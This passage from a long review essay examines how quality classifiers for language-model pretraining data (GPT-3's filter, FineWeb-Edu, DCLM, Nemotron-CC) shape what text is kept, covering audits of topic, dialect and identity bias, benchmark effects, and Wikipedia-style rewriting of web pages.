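The filter gave similar scores to news outlets with high and low ratings for factual reliability. This is unsurprising for a classifier that counts words, since a false report and a true one can share nearly all their vocabulary. Developers therefore can't rely on this filter to remove misinformation, but the result doesn't show that the filter makes misinformation more common than it is on the raw web.

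The result was less clear-cut for essays from the TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The filter's scores were only weakly related to examiners' marks and also varied with the essay question. Examiners reward grammar and organisation, which word counts capture poorly. The essays all come from learners under exam conditions, so they are weak evidence of how the filter would rank experienced writers.

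Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, the filter scored nonfiction and novels higher than poetry and plays. The difference is more likely due to form than merit, because all of these works won the prize and the reference texts contain much more continuous prose than verse or dialogue.

The three checks are evidence against calling the filtered text "quality" without specifying what it is good for, but not against using the filter to lower prediction error, which is all OpenAI said it did.

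### The same filter on ten million websites

School newspapers are a tiny and unusual part of the web. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten filters, including a copy of GPT-3's, on 10.3 million websites whose owners had written a page about themselves. From these pages they extracted each site's topic, location, whether it belonged to an individual or an organisation, and any occupation the owner mentioned. They then used the filters to score another page from each site.

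Topic again strongly influenced the scores. If the copy of the GPT-3 filter kept only the top-scoring 10% of all pages, it would keep 27% of pages from news and media sites and 24% from sites about writing and books. If it removed only the bottom 10%, it would remove 21% of pages from sites about homes and 18% from cleaning services. Scores varied similarly by occupation. Keeping the top 10% would keep 38% of correspondents' pages, and removing the bottom 10% would remove 33% of home inspectors' pages.

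Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to do better than individuals, because organisations can pay for editing, but every filter favoured individuals. Organisations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive, and many belonged to online shops. Even within a single topic, nearly all the filters still favoured individuals.

This complicates the result about first and second person. Among school opinion pieces, the filter scores less personal articles higher. On the web as a whole, where the alternative to a personal page is often a product catalogue, it scores the personal page higher, although it gives lower scores to one group of blogs. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-3's training text ended up more or less personal than the raw web, and neither study trained a model to see how it would write.

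The links with social status were weaker. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower, while the scores of a country's pages had no significant relationship with its gross domestic product. The clearest geographic effect came from filters meant only to identify English. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as a page from Northern Europe, partly because many Asian sites mix English with another language.

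### Later audits of dialect and identity

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters on texts in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar, and texts in what they call White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as reference text, even though Wikipedia contains mostly mainstream English.

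The comparison has a serious weakness because the classifier that chose the texts was built on Twitter posts and works badly on web pages. When speakers of African American Language checked a different web dataset, they found the dialect's features in fewer than a third of the texts that this classifier had marked as at least 80% likely to contain it. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names. Developers intend filters to remove such lists, so the count of 13 probably overstates the bias against the dialect itself.

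*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined four filters for hateful, toxic or sexual text. Two student annotators would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. A list of slurs flagged a slightly larger share of the sentences mentioning cisgender people. These filters are designed to detect harmful text, so the results are not evidence about GPT-3's classifier, but such filters can remove discussion of sexuality along with abuse.

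Filtering can remove text written by a group of people from a model's training data without reducing the model's knowledge about them. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, extended two English quality classifiers to more than 100 languages and trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on the top-scoring 10% of pages. They found no harm to the models' scores on tests of regional and cultural knowledge. Such tests measure knowledge of facts, which a model can learn from an encyclopedia, rather than familiarity with local ways of writing.

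### Does every reference text carry a language ideology?

From their results, Gururangan and colleagues argue more broadly that treating any collection of text as high quality entails a language ideology. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) explains that this sociolinguistic term means a set of shared beliefs about a language and its speakers that is tied to power and social rank. The best-known example is the belief that one standard variety is correct and the others are defective, although linguists regard all varieties as equally valid. An ideology in this sense need not be political or conscious, so an engineer who chooses Wikipedia because everyone else does has still ranked some people's English above other people's.

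One reply is that any filter has to favor some kind of text. Training on unfiltered Common Crawl is also a choice, and it gives the most weight to spam and shop listings. If every possible reference text carries an ideology, then this is not a fault specific to GPT-3's filter.

This reply is correct, but it doesn't address the practical demand from Gururangan and colleagues that developers be more open about what they include and justify it. OpenAI offered very little justification. Developers can give a reason for their choice by comparing reference texts, as *DataComp-LM* (2024) did. Keeping the top 10% of pages each time, it found that Wikipedia alone did better than an approximation of GPT-3's reference mix on one benchmark score (27.0 to 24.4) and worse on another (19.1 to 20.0). Such a reason still depends on the benchmarks, which Deas and colleagues consider unlikely to contain any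 African American Language.

Gao provides a better argument for caution because it doesn't depend on a view about ideology. He trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from weaker and stronger versions of a GPT-3-style filter that used web pages linked from Reddit as its reference. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Beyond a certain strictness, the filter also discarded a growing share of pages resembling books and medical abstracts. It was removing good text that differed from the reference pages, which is a drawback by the developer's own standards.

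Even if the filter's demographic effects are modest, they could noticeably change the mix of writers across billions of pages, because OpenAI's selection rule turns small differences in score into larger differences in selection. Losing 5 points reduces a page's chance of selection by between 20% and 36%, depending on its starting score. The filter would still be a poor guide to any one writer's background, since an R² of 14% leaves most of the variation unexplained and AboutMe found only a small link with occupational prestige.

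The claim about ideology is weaker where it attributes the filter's selections entirely to the reference text. Lucy and colleagues built two filters from Wikipedia, one a classifier like GPT-3's and the other based on perplexity. The two filters' average scores for 50 topics had a correlation of only 0.38. When each filter kept the top 10% of pages, religious sites were among the five topics with the highest share of pages kept under the perplexity filter, at 19%, but not under the classifier. The amount of religious writing a model learns from therefore depends on the filtering method as well as the choice of Wikipedia as the reference.

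## FineWeb-Edu: choosing web pages by educational score

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) had a language model rate a sample of web pages for their value in teaching schoolchildren, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. This is a more direct approach than comparing web pages with Wikipedia or with pages that Reddit users have linked to, since those filters select for whatever their sources contain. Microsoft and Meta had already filtered text in a similar way for Phi-3 and Llama 3, but kept their classifiers private. The prompt, classifier and test models for FineWeb-Edu are all public, so others can check what educational filtering does.

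### From 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion

FineWeb-Edu starts from FineWeb, which contains 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl. FineWeb's filters are simple rules that don't measure how educational a page is. They remove adult sites, pages with many repeated or very short lines, and pages where few lines end in punctuation.

FineWeb already repeats some pages, because the team removed near-duplicates within each snapshot but not between snapshots. A page that stayed online for years can therefore appear many times. The team had first tried removing duplicates across all the snapshots, which left 4 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion and barely improved the models. In one snapshot from 2013, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the text removed, with more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords. Pages that recur across snapshots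 seem better on the whole, and FineWeb gives them extra weight before any classifier scores them.

For the educational score, the team had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, rate 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5. They used 410,000 of these ratings to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and kept the other 50,000 to test it. The classifier first uses an existing model, Snowflake-arctic-embed-m, to turn a page into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text. A linear regression then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to predict Llama's rating. The team trained only the regression and left the embedding model frozen, so the classifier can use a feature of a page only if the embedding records it.

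Embeddings may record topic better than style. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) grouped web pages by embeddings from a different model. The groups matched the pages' topics much more closely than their formats, with scores of 0.46 and 0.13 on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). A regression can still detect some style in an embedding, but topic is probably easier to detect.

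The team rounded the predicted ratings to whole numbers and kept pages with a 3 or higher. On the test pages, the classifier had an F1 score of 82% at separating those that Llama had rated 3 or higher from the rest. Scoring all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours on H100 graphics processors. The pages that passed contain 1.3 trillion tokens. *FineWeb*, a longer online report from the team's company, Hugging Face, gives the share removed as 92%, so the remaining pages' weight in the data rose by a factor of about 12. Hugging Face also released a 5.4-trillion-token version with a threshold of 2, which raised the weight of its pages by a factor of less than 3.

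### What the prompt rewards

Llama awarded points one at a time because the team found this worked better than asking for a single overall rating. The table paraphrases the five criteria and separates what a page has to contain from how it has to be written.

| Point | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some basic information on an educational topic, perhaps among advertisements | No requirement |
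| 2 | Some material that bears on education, perhaps superficial or mixed with other things | No requirement; the writing may be disorganised and incoherent |
| 3 | Key concepts from school curricula | Coherent, perhaps like a textbook introduction or a basic tutorial |
| 4 | Substantial teaching material for grade school or below, such as exercises with solutions, and little else | Clear, consistent and focused, like a textbook chapter |
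| 5 | Thorough insight, perfectly suited to primary or grade school, with nothing complex or off the subject | Detailed reasoning that is easy to follow |

Most of the scale's demands on style apply above 3 points, where they hardly matter because FineWeb-Edu gives the same weight to every page with 3 points or more. A page therefore gains nothing from the clear, consistent writing that earns a fourth point. To reach 3 points, a page needs ideas from the school curriculum and reasonably coherent prose. The scale also suggests, but doesn't require, a resemblance to a textbook introduction, which may well have led Llama to favour pages that look like one.

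The criteria don't cover neutrality, politeness, factual accuracy or the use of "I" and "you". A page arguing for a flat tax could earn 3 points if it explained taxation clearly enough for a classroom. The prompt mentions textbooks and tutorials but not encyclopedias. Of the three invented passages about feeding ducks, the lesson fits these criteria best. The forum post gives the same advice but barely introduces a concept. Because presentation affects the score, rewriting a page can raise it without adding any facts.

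The team specified primary and grade school so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as arXiv abstracts. A threshold of 3 rather than 4 or 5 still lets some advanced pages through.

### Higher exam scores and a small loss of common sense

To test FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues trained one 1.71-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb and another on 350 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu. Both datasets are larger than that, so neither run had to repeat data.

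Accuracy on MMLU rose from 33% to 37%. Guessing on this four-choice exam gives 25%, so the margin over guessing grew from 8 points to 12. On ARC, a set of school science questions, accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. The FineWeb-Edu model reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion training tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next best public dataset on this exam, needed about 300 billion.

By contrast, Hugging Face reports that scores fell slightly in the long training run on HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. In shorter runs, thresholds above 3 further improved knowledge and reasoning scores but clearly lowered scores on HellaSwag and on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. The threshold of 3 is therefore a compromise between the two kinds of benchmark.

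Wettig and colleagues found the same pattern when they applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to a separate pool of 200 billion tokens and trained 1-billion-parameter models on the 29 billion highest-scoring tokens. Accuracy on the harder part of ARC rose from 34.0% to 42.3%, while HellaSwag fell from 57.5% to 56.0% and PIQA from 71.3% to 69.9%.

The likely reason is that people describe cooking, sport and household repairs on pages that aren't useful for teaching. Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They fixed the shares of topics and formats at values tuned for MMLU and HellaSwag together, and used the educational score only to choose pages within each category. HellaSwag rose to 62.5%, and MMLU barely changed, at 34.2%. Choosing educational pages evidently doesn't have to hurt a model's common sense, as long as enough of the pages are about everyday life.

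### How much of the effect is a change of subject

Penedo and colleagues compared the topics of 50,000 pages from each dataset. The groups that grew most included education and teaching, and history, culture and politics. Business, finance and law shrank, as did entertainment and film, and travel and real estate.

A model trained on FineWeb-Edu could differ from one trained on FineWeb simply because it has seen more history and fewer film reviews. To separate this effect from that of choosing individual pages, Wettig and colleagues sorted web pages into 24 topics and 24 formats (tutorials, comment sections, academic writing and so on) and measured the share of each among the pages that each quality classifier selected. They then trained models on pages chosen at random in the same proportions.

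| Training text | MMLU | Average of nine tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality classifier | 30.3 | 51.6 | 12.1 |
| Chosen by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 34.3 | 54.2 | 14.7 |
| Random pages, same topics | 32.5 | 52.4 | 12.6 |
| Random pages, same formats | 32.8 | 52.5 | 12.3 |
| Random pages, same topics and formats | 33.2 | 53.8 | 12.9 |
| Chosen by the DCLM classifier | 33.4 | 55.1 | 14.0 |
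| Random pages, same topics and formats as DCLM's choice | 32.0 | 52.8 | 12.5 |

Matching FineWeb-Edu's topics and formats alone recovers 84% of the average gain (2.2 of 2.6 points). The classifier raises perplexity by 2.6, but the matched mixture raises it by only 0.8.

So most of the benefit comes from the kinds of page the classifier scores highly, while most of the loss of fit to ordinary web text comes from how it scores pages of the same kind. Within a kind, the scores probably depend on style. They also depend on finer differences of subject, because a category such as science and technology includes both a lesson on photosynthesis and the announcement of a new phone.

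### The perplexity table as evidence on register

Penedo and colleagues measured how well their models predicted the many kinds of text in Paloma, a collection built for this purpose. The last column below shows FineWeb-Edu's perplexity divided by FineWeb's, so a value above 1 means that educational filtering made predictions worse.

| Test text | FineWeb | FineWeb-Edu | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
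| Papers on arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 | 0.72 |
| Computer code on GitHub | 5.6 | 5.2 | 0.93 |
| Wikipedia | 8.7 | 8.6 | 0.98 |
| Books | 22.1 | 24.0 | 1.08 |
| General web pages (C4) | 12.7 | 15.6 | 1.23 |
| Reddit | 23.8 | 29.9 | 1.25 |
| Red Pill Talk, a men's forum | 33.9 | 42.9 | 1.27 |
| Tweets aligned with white speakers | 98.5 | 192.4 | 1.95 |
| Tweets in African American English | 246.9 | 575.1 | 2.33 |

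A ratio of 1.25 means that the FineWeb-Edu model gives each token of a Reddit post, on average, 80% of the probability that the FineWeb model gives it. For the tweets in African American English, it gives each token 43%. The ratios are safer to compare than the raw perplexities, which depend partly on how unusual spellings split into tokens.

The overall order is what one would expect from a shift away from conversation, with formal technical writing at the top, edited prose in the middle, and the shortest and most casual writing at the bottom. The largest gain was on arXiv, even though the team had designed the prompt to avoid favouring it. Lessons about science evidently help a model predict research papers.

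Results on Wikipedia hardly changed, and results on books got slightly worse. GPT-3's developers had used both as examples of good text, and educational filtering is evidently a poor substitute for upweighting either. The Wikipedia results also vary with the sample. The ratio is 1.02 on another version of Wikipedia, but the FineWeb-Edu model did better on WikiText-103, a set of good and featured articles. Mansour and Heckel's much smaller models had shown no improvement on WikiText-103.

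#### Topic and register are hard to separate

The table is harder to interpret because the ratios vary widely between subjects within Wikipedia, even though all the articles are in roughly the same register.

| Wikipedia articles on | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Islam (the "Allah" category) | 0.77 |
| Mathematics | 0.78 |
| History by period | 0.85 |
| Philosophy | 0.91 |
| Mass media | 1.26 |
| Sports and recreation | 1.30 |
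| Arts and entertainment | 1.39 |

The model's fit worsens more on encyclopedia articles about films than on Reddit threads, so topic alone could explain the poorer fit to Reddit. The ratio of 1.25 is therefore not good evidence that the model has lost the forum register. The Twitter ratios are better evidence, since they are far outside the range for Wikipedia subjects and topic alone is unlikely to explain them.

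#### Abusive forums and a dialect

Red Pill Talk is one of nine sources in Paloma from the "manosphere", a network of men's websites known for hostility to women. The average ratio for the nine sources is 1.22, slightly lower than for ordinary Reddit posts. If educational filtering specifically removed abusive views, these forums should have lost more fit than ordinary Reddit posts did. Red Pill Talk's ratio therefore does not show that the filter reduces misogyny.

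The simpler explanation is that neither a post about seduction techniques nor a tweet about last night's game introduces a concept from the school curriculum. Both would score below 3 even if insults and dialect had no effect on Llama's scores. The threshold therefore removes much abuse along with much harmless conversation, including conversation in varieties of English that are rare in textbooks.

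The rise in perplexity on African American English tweets partly reflects a rise on tweets in general. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of it also appears in the white-aligned tweets. The remaining fifth is specific to the African American English sample and widens a disparity that was already large before educational filtering. The FineWeb model's perplexity was 2.5 times as high on these tweets as on the white-aligned ones, and with FineWeb-Edu the ratio rose to 3.0.

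Document counts suggest a steeper loss. Deas and colleagues classified about 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language, their term for the same variety, but only 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, a thirtyfold drop. Part of that drop is probably due to the removal of junk, because their classifier also mislabels lists of search terms as African American Language.

Some of the text that contains the dialect is also a poor sample of how people speak. In C4, about 12% of the documents the classifier picked out share long strings of words with hip-hop lyrics. Native speakers judged that 51% of the texts with recognisable features of the dialect were unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from corporate social media accounts imitating the dialect. Filtering out such text may do speakers little harm.

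The tweets are a better sample of everyday use, and the poorer fit on them could have practical consequences. Deas and colleagues cite research in which African American users preferred a chatbot to answer in mainstream English. Those users would still want it to understand what they write, and a model that assigns lower probability to their sentences is more likely to misinterpret them.

#### Why fit is not stance

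A model's perplexity on a forum's posts does not show whether the text it generates would express the members' views. A model trained only on Victorian schoolbooks would predict a modern misogynist forum very badly, because the slang and references would be missing from its training data, but it might still complete a sentence about women's abilities in a way the members would applaud. A model trained on many careful rebuttals that quote the forum at length might predict its posts quite well, yet usually produce arguments against them.

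The FineWeb-Edu model's fit also worsened on the white-aligned tweets, far more than on any manosphere source, but this does not show that the model disagrees with the people who wrote them. Researchers have to test for stance directly. An educational score is also not a safety filter, since harmful text remains in FineWeb-Edu.

### Words that appear near "man" and "woman"

Penedo and colleagues also looked for social bias in samples of about 10 billion tokens from each dataset. They chose eleven terms for gender, religion and age, such as "man", "woman", "christian" and "young". For each term, they took every document that contained it and scored the other words in those documents by TF-IDF, which is high for words that are frequent in a document but rare elsewhere. They then compared each word's score for one term with its average across the related terms to find words that were unusually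 typical of documents that mention, for example, women.

In FineWeb, "woman" tends to appear with "love", "dating" and "family", and "man" with "god", "police" and "good". In FineWeb-Edu, "woman" is associated with words such as "pregnancy", "cancer", "mother" and "children", while "man" is still associated with "god", and slightly with "war", "great" and "king". These associations have less to do with intimacy, and the team considers them more typical of writing about history and health. The religious terms in FineWeb reflect how much of the web consists of dating advertisements. "Dating" scores 0.212 in documents that mention "jewish" and 0.192 in those that mention "christian", but only 0.009 in those that mention "atheist".

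Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. Many people would rather have a model learn about women from medical articles than from dating sites. But the dataset still contains stereotypes, since men appear with kings and wars and women with pregnancy and children. These associations reflect the subjects of traditional history and health lessons.

The method can't distinguish a document that endorses an association from one that criticises it. A feminist history of the monarchy would strengthen the link between "man" and "king" just as a royalist one would. "Man" can also mean humanity, which may explain some of its link with "god". Most of the gender differences are small. In FineWeb, for example, "god" scores 0.018 with "man" and 0.012 with "woman". The analysis covers only the training text, so it doesn't show whether a model trained on FineWeb-Edu would write about men and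 women any differently.

### DCLM's classifier and its conversational examples

The classifier in *DataComp-LM* also favours explanation, but in a more conversational style. It was trained on about 400,000 examples. Half are good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of AI-written answers, and ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations. The other half are random web pages. The Olmo team later used both collections too. The classifier uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it is closer to GPT-3's filter than to FineWeb-Edu's classifier, which uses embeddings. The developers kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

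The choice of good examples strongly affected the results. The developers tested it with models of about 7 billion parameters, scoring each on 22 tasks on a scale where 0 meant guessing and 100 meant a perfect result. Using instructions and Reddit explanations as the good examples gave a score of 41.0, compared with 37.5 for an approximation of GPT-3's reference texts and 35.7 for Wikipedia alone. For these benchmarks, pages that resemble explanatory answers to questions were more useful than pages that resemble an encyclopedia. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7.

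The finished DCLM dataset also did much better than FineWeb-Edu. Models with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8% on MMLU after training on 280 billion tokens of DCLM, and 37.3% after training on the same amount of FineWeb-Edu. Not all of this gap is due to the classifiers, because the datasets also differ in text extraction and duplicate removal. When Wettig and colleagues applied both classifiers to the same pool, the resulting models scored about the same. The model trained on the DCLM classifier's selection averaged 55.1 and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu's averaged 54.2, while on MMLU they scored 33.4 and 34.3.

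The classifiers differ more clearly in what they keep, with DCLM's retaining far more pages about entertainment and games than FineWeb-Edu's, and more comment sections and creative writing. Matching the topics and formats DCLM's classifier selects recovers only 35% of its average gain, so the gain depends more on which pages it chooses within each category. It also keeps more African American Language. Deas and colleagues put the share at about 0.01% of documents, roughly twelve times FineWeb-Edu's but less than half of FineWeb's.

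DCLM's method could affect a base model's default tone. It gives more weight to pages that resemble chatbot answers, so the model may pick up some of an assistant's manner before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Benchmark scores can't show whether this happens. The developers tested whether training on such pages leaves less for instruction tuning to improve, and found that it does not.

### A gain that reversed in a larger model

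Most of these experiments used small models, and at least one effect of FineWeb-Edu changes direction with model size. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) trained models of 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures of web text, code and curated sources such as Wikipedia. Web text made up 25% to 65% of each mixture and came from FineWeb-Edu, DCLM or RefinedWeb, a web dataset without an educational filter. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using FineWeb-Edu instead of RefinedWeb.

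| Kind of test | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +2.1 | +2.5 |
| Natural language inference | +5.0 | −4.4 |

In natural language inference, a model judges whether one statement follows from another. A developer who had tested only the smaller model would have expected a solid gain in the larger one, but the larger model showed a loss of similar size. The reversal was smaller but still present after instruction fine-tuning.

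Although the smaller model was more accurate with FineWeb-Edu, its confidence became a worse guide to its accuracy. Across the inference tests, Fan and colleagues found that the correlation between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.68 with RefinedWeb to −0.12 with FineWeb-Edu at 240 million parameters. At 1 billion parameters, the correlation rose slightly.

Two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and the inference tests may be unreliable for models this small. On MNLI, one of the four tests, the smaller models that scored better before fine-tuning tended to score slightly worse than the others afterwards (the correlation across mixtures was −0.34). The larger models also trained on about four times as much text, so the reversal may not be due to size alone.

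*DataComp-LM* gives more reason to trust small experiments. Across ten ways of selecting data, results at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with those at 400 million and 0.96 with those at 1 billion. These correlations are for a broad measure of performance, which can stay stable while individual abilities move in opposite directions. The science result in the table barely changes with size, which is consistent with this. The perplexity ratios for Reddit and Twitter come from models of only one size, so it is unclear how far they apply to the much larger models people use.

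## Educational classifiers and Wikipedia-style rewriting

FineWeb-Edu's educational scores depend partly on presentation, so a page might get a higher score just by looking more like an encyclopedia article. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by rewriting pages and scoring them again. Developers also use this kind of rewriting to produce hundreds of billions of tokens of training text.

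### The same pages in Wikipedia style

Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz took 100,000 random pages from FineWeb and had a chat model, Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct, rewrite each one in Wikipedia style. They told it to keep every fact, even unimportant ones, add nothing, preserve exact names, dates and places, and stay within 10% of the original length. They then scored both versions with three classifiers. One was FineWeb-Edu's, and the other two were NVIDIA's NemoCurator classifiers, which were built in much the same way but with ratings from different language models.

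| Classifier | Mean score, original | Mean score, rewritten | Pages that newly reach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.19 | 1.49 | 6% |
| NemoCurator Mixtral | 1.17 | 1.60 | over 7% |
| NemoCurator Nemotron | 1.18 | 1.59 | 5% |

The paper's abstract puts FineWeb-Edu's share at about 7%, but its results section gives 6%. The table lists only mean scores, so it can't be used to check either figure. The 6% is more likely to be correct because the results section gives a separate figure for each classifier, and the figure above 7% is for NemoCurator Mixtral.

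A mean rise of 0.3 points could let many more pages through the filter, because FineWeb-Edu normally keeps only about 8% of FineWeb's tokens. If a similar share of pages normally passes, another 6% of pages would increase the number accepted by about three-quarters. The net increase would be smaller if rewriting also moved some pages below the threshold, but the paper doesn't report how many did.

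In a second test, FineWeb-Edu's classifier scored 20,000 pages from each of 26 subject domains, and the average score rose after rewriting in every domain. For books and literature, nearly three-quarters of the rewritten pages scored above the median for the original pages.

Neither test included a control in which Qwen rewrote the pages in some other style. Part of the rise could therefore come from tidier sentences and added headings rather than from anything specific to Wikipedia.

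### A tea review before and after

One of the paper's examples is a review of a tea with rose and chocolate chips. The reviewer calls it "one of the most perfect cups of teas I've had", describes putting the chips straight into the cup, and gives the amount of water and the steeping times. FineWeb-Edu's classifier gave this page a score of 0.52.

Qwen's version has the heading "Preparation and Experience of a Notable Cup of Tea" and describes what "a user" did. It keeps the measurements and flavours but changes more than the style. The reviewer wrote "I think" before suggesting that the chips had made the bottom of the cup sweeter, and the rewrite presents this guess as fact. It attributes the "most perfect" verdict to the user but calls the tea "wonderfully floral" without attribution.

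The rewritten page scored 2.76, below FineWeb-Edu's threshold of 3, but the filter keeps it because FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to whole numbers before applying the threshold. The original page's score rounds to 1, so the filter drops it.

This is an extreme case, with a rise about seven times the average. A post inviting readers to reply to a haiku rose from −0.04 to 1.79, still too low to pass. A page offering teachers an activity on binary code was already about teaching, and its score barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.15.

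### Is the higher score a mistake?

The rewritten tea review clearly doesn't merit the third point, because the rating prompt reserves that point for pages that introduce key concepts from school curricula, and the rewrite introduces none. But the prompt's criteria also include coherent writing, so a muddled page about photosynthesis would deserve a higher score after a clear rewrite. The averages combine both kinds of case.

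Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also had master's students rate 100 documents by the same criteria, with three students per document. The students' scores were on average 0.77 points lower than those of Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, a newer version of the model used to train FineWeb-Edu's classifier. This suggests that some of the overrating comes from the language model's ratings rather than from the classifier trained on them.

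The gap is probably not typical of web pages, however. The researchers picked documents whose classifier scores had changed most after rewriting, then spread the sample evenly over Llama's scores. Most web pages score low, so the sample has unusually many high scores, which are the most likely to be too high. The paper also doesn't give separate human scores for originals and rewrites, so it is unclear whether people would favour the Wikipedia style too.

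I think a classifier that relies on encyclopedic style can still choose well among existing pages, which is all it has to do, because on the ordinary web that style often occurs with educational content. But I think this defense weakens as the style becomes easier to produce. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that people could use rewriting to get propaganda past a filter. Ordinary AI-written web pages might have a similar advantage without anyone intending it.

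Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no models, so they did not test whether the newly accepted pages would improve one, and the indirect evidence is mixed. In *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026), which continued the training of existing models on Portuguese text, rewriting good pages raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score by 3.4 points, while rewriting poor pages raised it by only 0.5. The pattern was weaker at 1.1 billion parameters. However, *RePro* (2025) reports that using compute to rewrite weaker pages helped a 1-billion-parameter model more than using it to train longer on the best original pages.

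### What a quality score measures

Nait Saada and colleagues found other shortcuts in filters that learn to separate trusted text from ordinary web pages. When they used OpenOrca, a collection of AI-written answers, as the trusted text, the classifier gave shorter pages higher scores because OpenOrca's examples are short. The bias disappeared only when they chose ordinary web pages of similar length to train against.

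They also proposed a test of whether a score measures quality in a stronger sense. Clean text can be easier to learn from, so a model trained on it may predict messy text better than a model trained on the messy text itself:

*error on messy text after training on clean text ≤ error on messy text after training on messy text*

Datasets with different shares of scrambled documents mostly met this condition, but datasets with different classifier scores did not. The researchers concluded that the scores are closer to a measure of similarity in style or subject.

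Filtering may raise benchmark results because it favours text that resembles the benchmark questions. Nait Saada and colleagues divided a trusted collection into ten groups by classifier score. As they made the filter stricter, models got better at predicting the top group, which most resembled the benchmark questions, and worse at predicting the bottom one. With Wikipedia as the trusted text, filtering would presumably favour whatever is least like the ordinary web, which may include the most formal articles.

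In another experiment, they kept the top 20% of web pages as a large "good" collection, then used it as the reference for a second filter that kept only the top 1%. A model trained on the second selection reached 53.8% accuracy, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the large collection. They take this to mean that filtering can be better than collecting more good data. But the large collection was itself filtered web text, so the result doesn't show that filtered pages would work better than an equally large supply of real encyclopedia articles.

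These findings apply to FineWeb-Edu only by analogy, because its classifier learned from ratings and not from a trusted collection.

### Rewritten pages as training data

In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) introduced WRAP, a method that trains a model on web pages together with paraphrases of them. They had Mistral-7B, a small chat model, rewrite pages from C4 in four styles: very simple English, Wikipedia style, scholarly and obscure English, and questions with answers. For the Wikipedia style, they requested a paraphrase in "high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia" and gave no rules about keeping facts or opinions. They limited each passage to 300 tokens because paraphrases of longer ones tended to lose information.

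Training used equal amounts of original and rewritten text so that models would still learn to handle typos and other messy text. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 85 billion tokens of C4 plus rewrites averaged 49.4% on eight general tests, while a model trained on twice as much C4 without rewrites averaged 47.3%. But the rewrites in that comparison were questions and answers. A smaller experiment, with 35 billion tokens of C4, measured the effect of adding Wikipedia-style rewrites.

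| Training text | Eight general tests | Five specialised tests |
|---|---|---|
| C4 alone | 46.2 | 42.4 |
| C4 and Wikipedia-style rewrites | 46.7 | 40.8 |
| C4 and question-and-answer rewrites | 48.4 | 45.0 |

The Wikipedia-style rewrites barely helped on the general tests and lowered the specialised average. That drop comes from one medical test, PubMedQA, where the score fell from 55.0 to 46.2, while scores on the other four specialised tests changed little. Training on questions helped more, which is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist largely of questions.

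In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) found a similar ranking. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens. Each mix was half original pages with high educational scores and half rewrites of such pages. Averaged over 12 benchmarks, the model trained on the original pages alone scored 11.82, and the one trained on the mix with Wikipedia-style rewrites scored 13.14. Scores were higher when the rewrites were tutorials (14.30), lists of frequently asked questions (14.45) or mathematics problems (15.31). A model trained on unmodified pages from DCLM scored 13.77, so choosing different web pages helped more than rewriting these ones in Wikipedia style.

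#### Nemotron-CC

NVIDIA nevertheless used Wikipedia-style rewriting on a very large scale. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) describe a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are rewrites by Mistral NeMo 12B. They first scored pages with three classifiers and took the highest score for each page. One reason to combine classifiers is that they often disagree. In one web snapshot, only 10% of the pages rated highly by either FineWeb-Edu's classifier or DCLM's were rated highly by both.

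For low-scoring pages, Su and colleagues used WRAP's Wikipedia prompt to remove errors and noise. For high-scoring pages, they used five prompts to produce new versions that could replace repeated passes over the same text.

| Original pages | Form of the rewrite | Rewritten tokens (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Low-scoring | Wikipedia style | 336.3 |
| High-scoring | Wikipedia style | 372.9 |
| High-scoring | Questions and answers | 499.5 |
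| High-scoring | Knowledge restated as in textbooks and Wikipedia | 303.6 |
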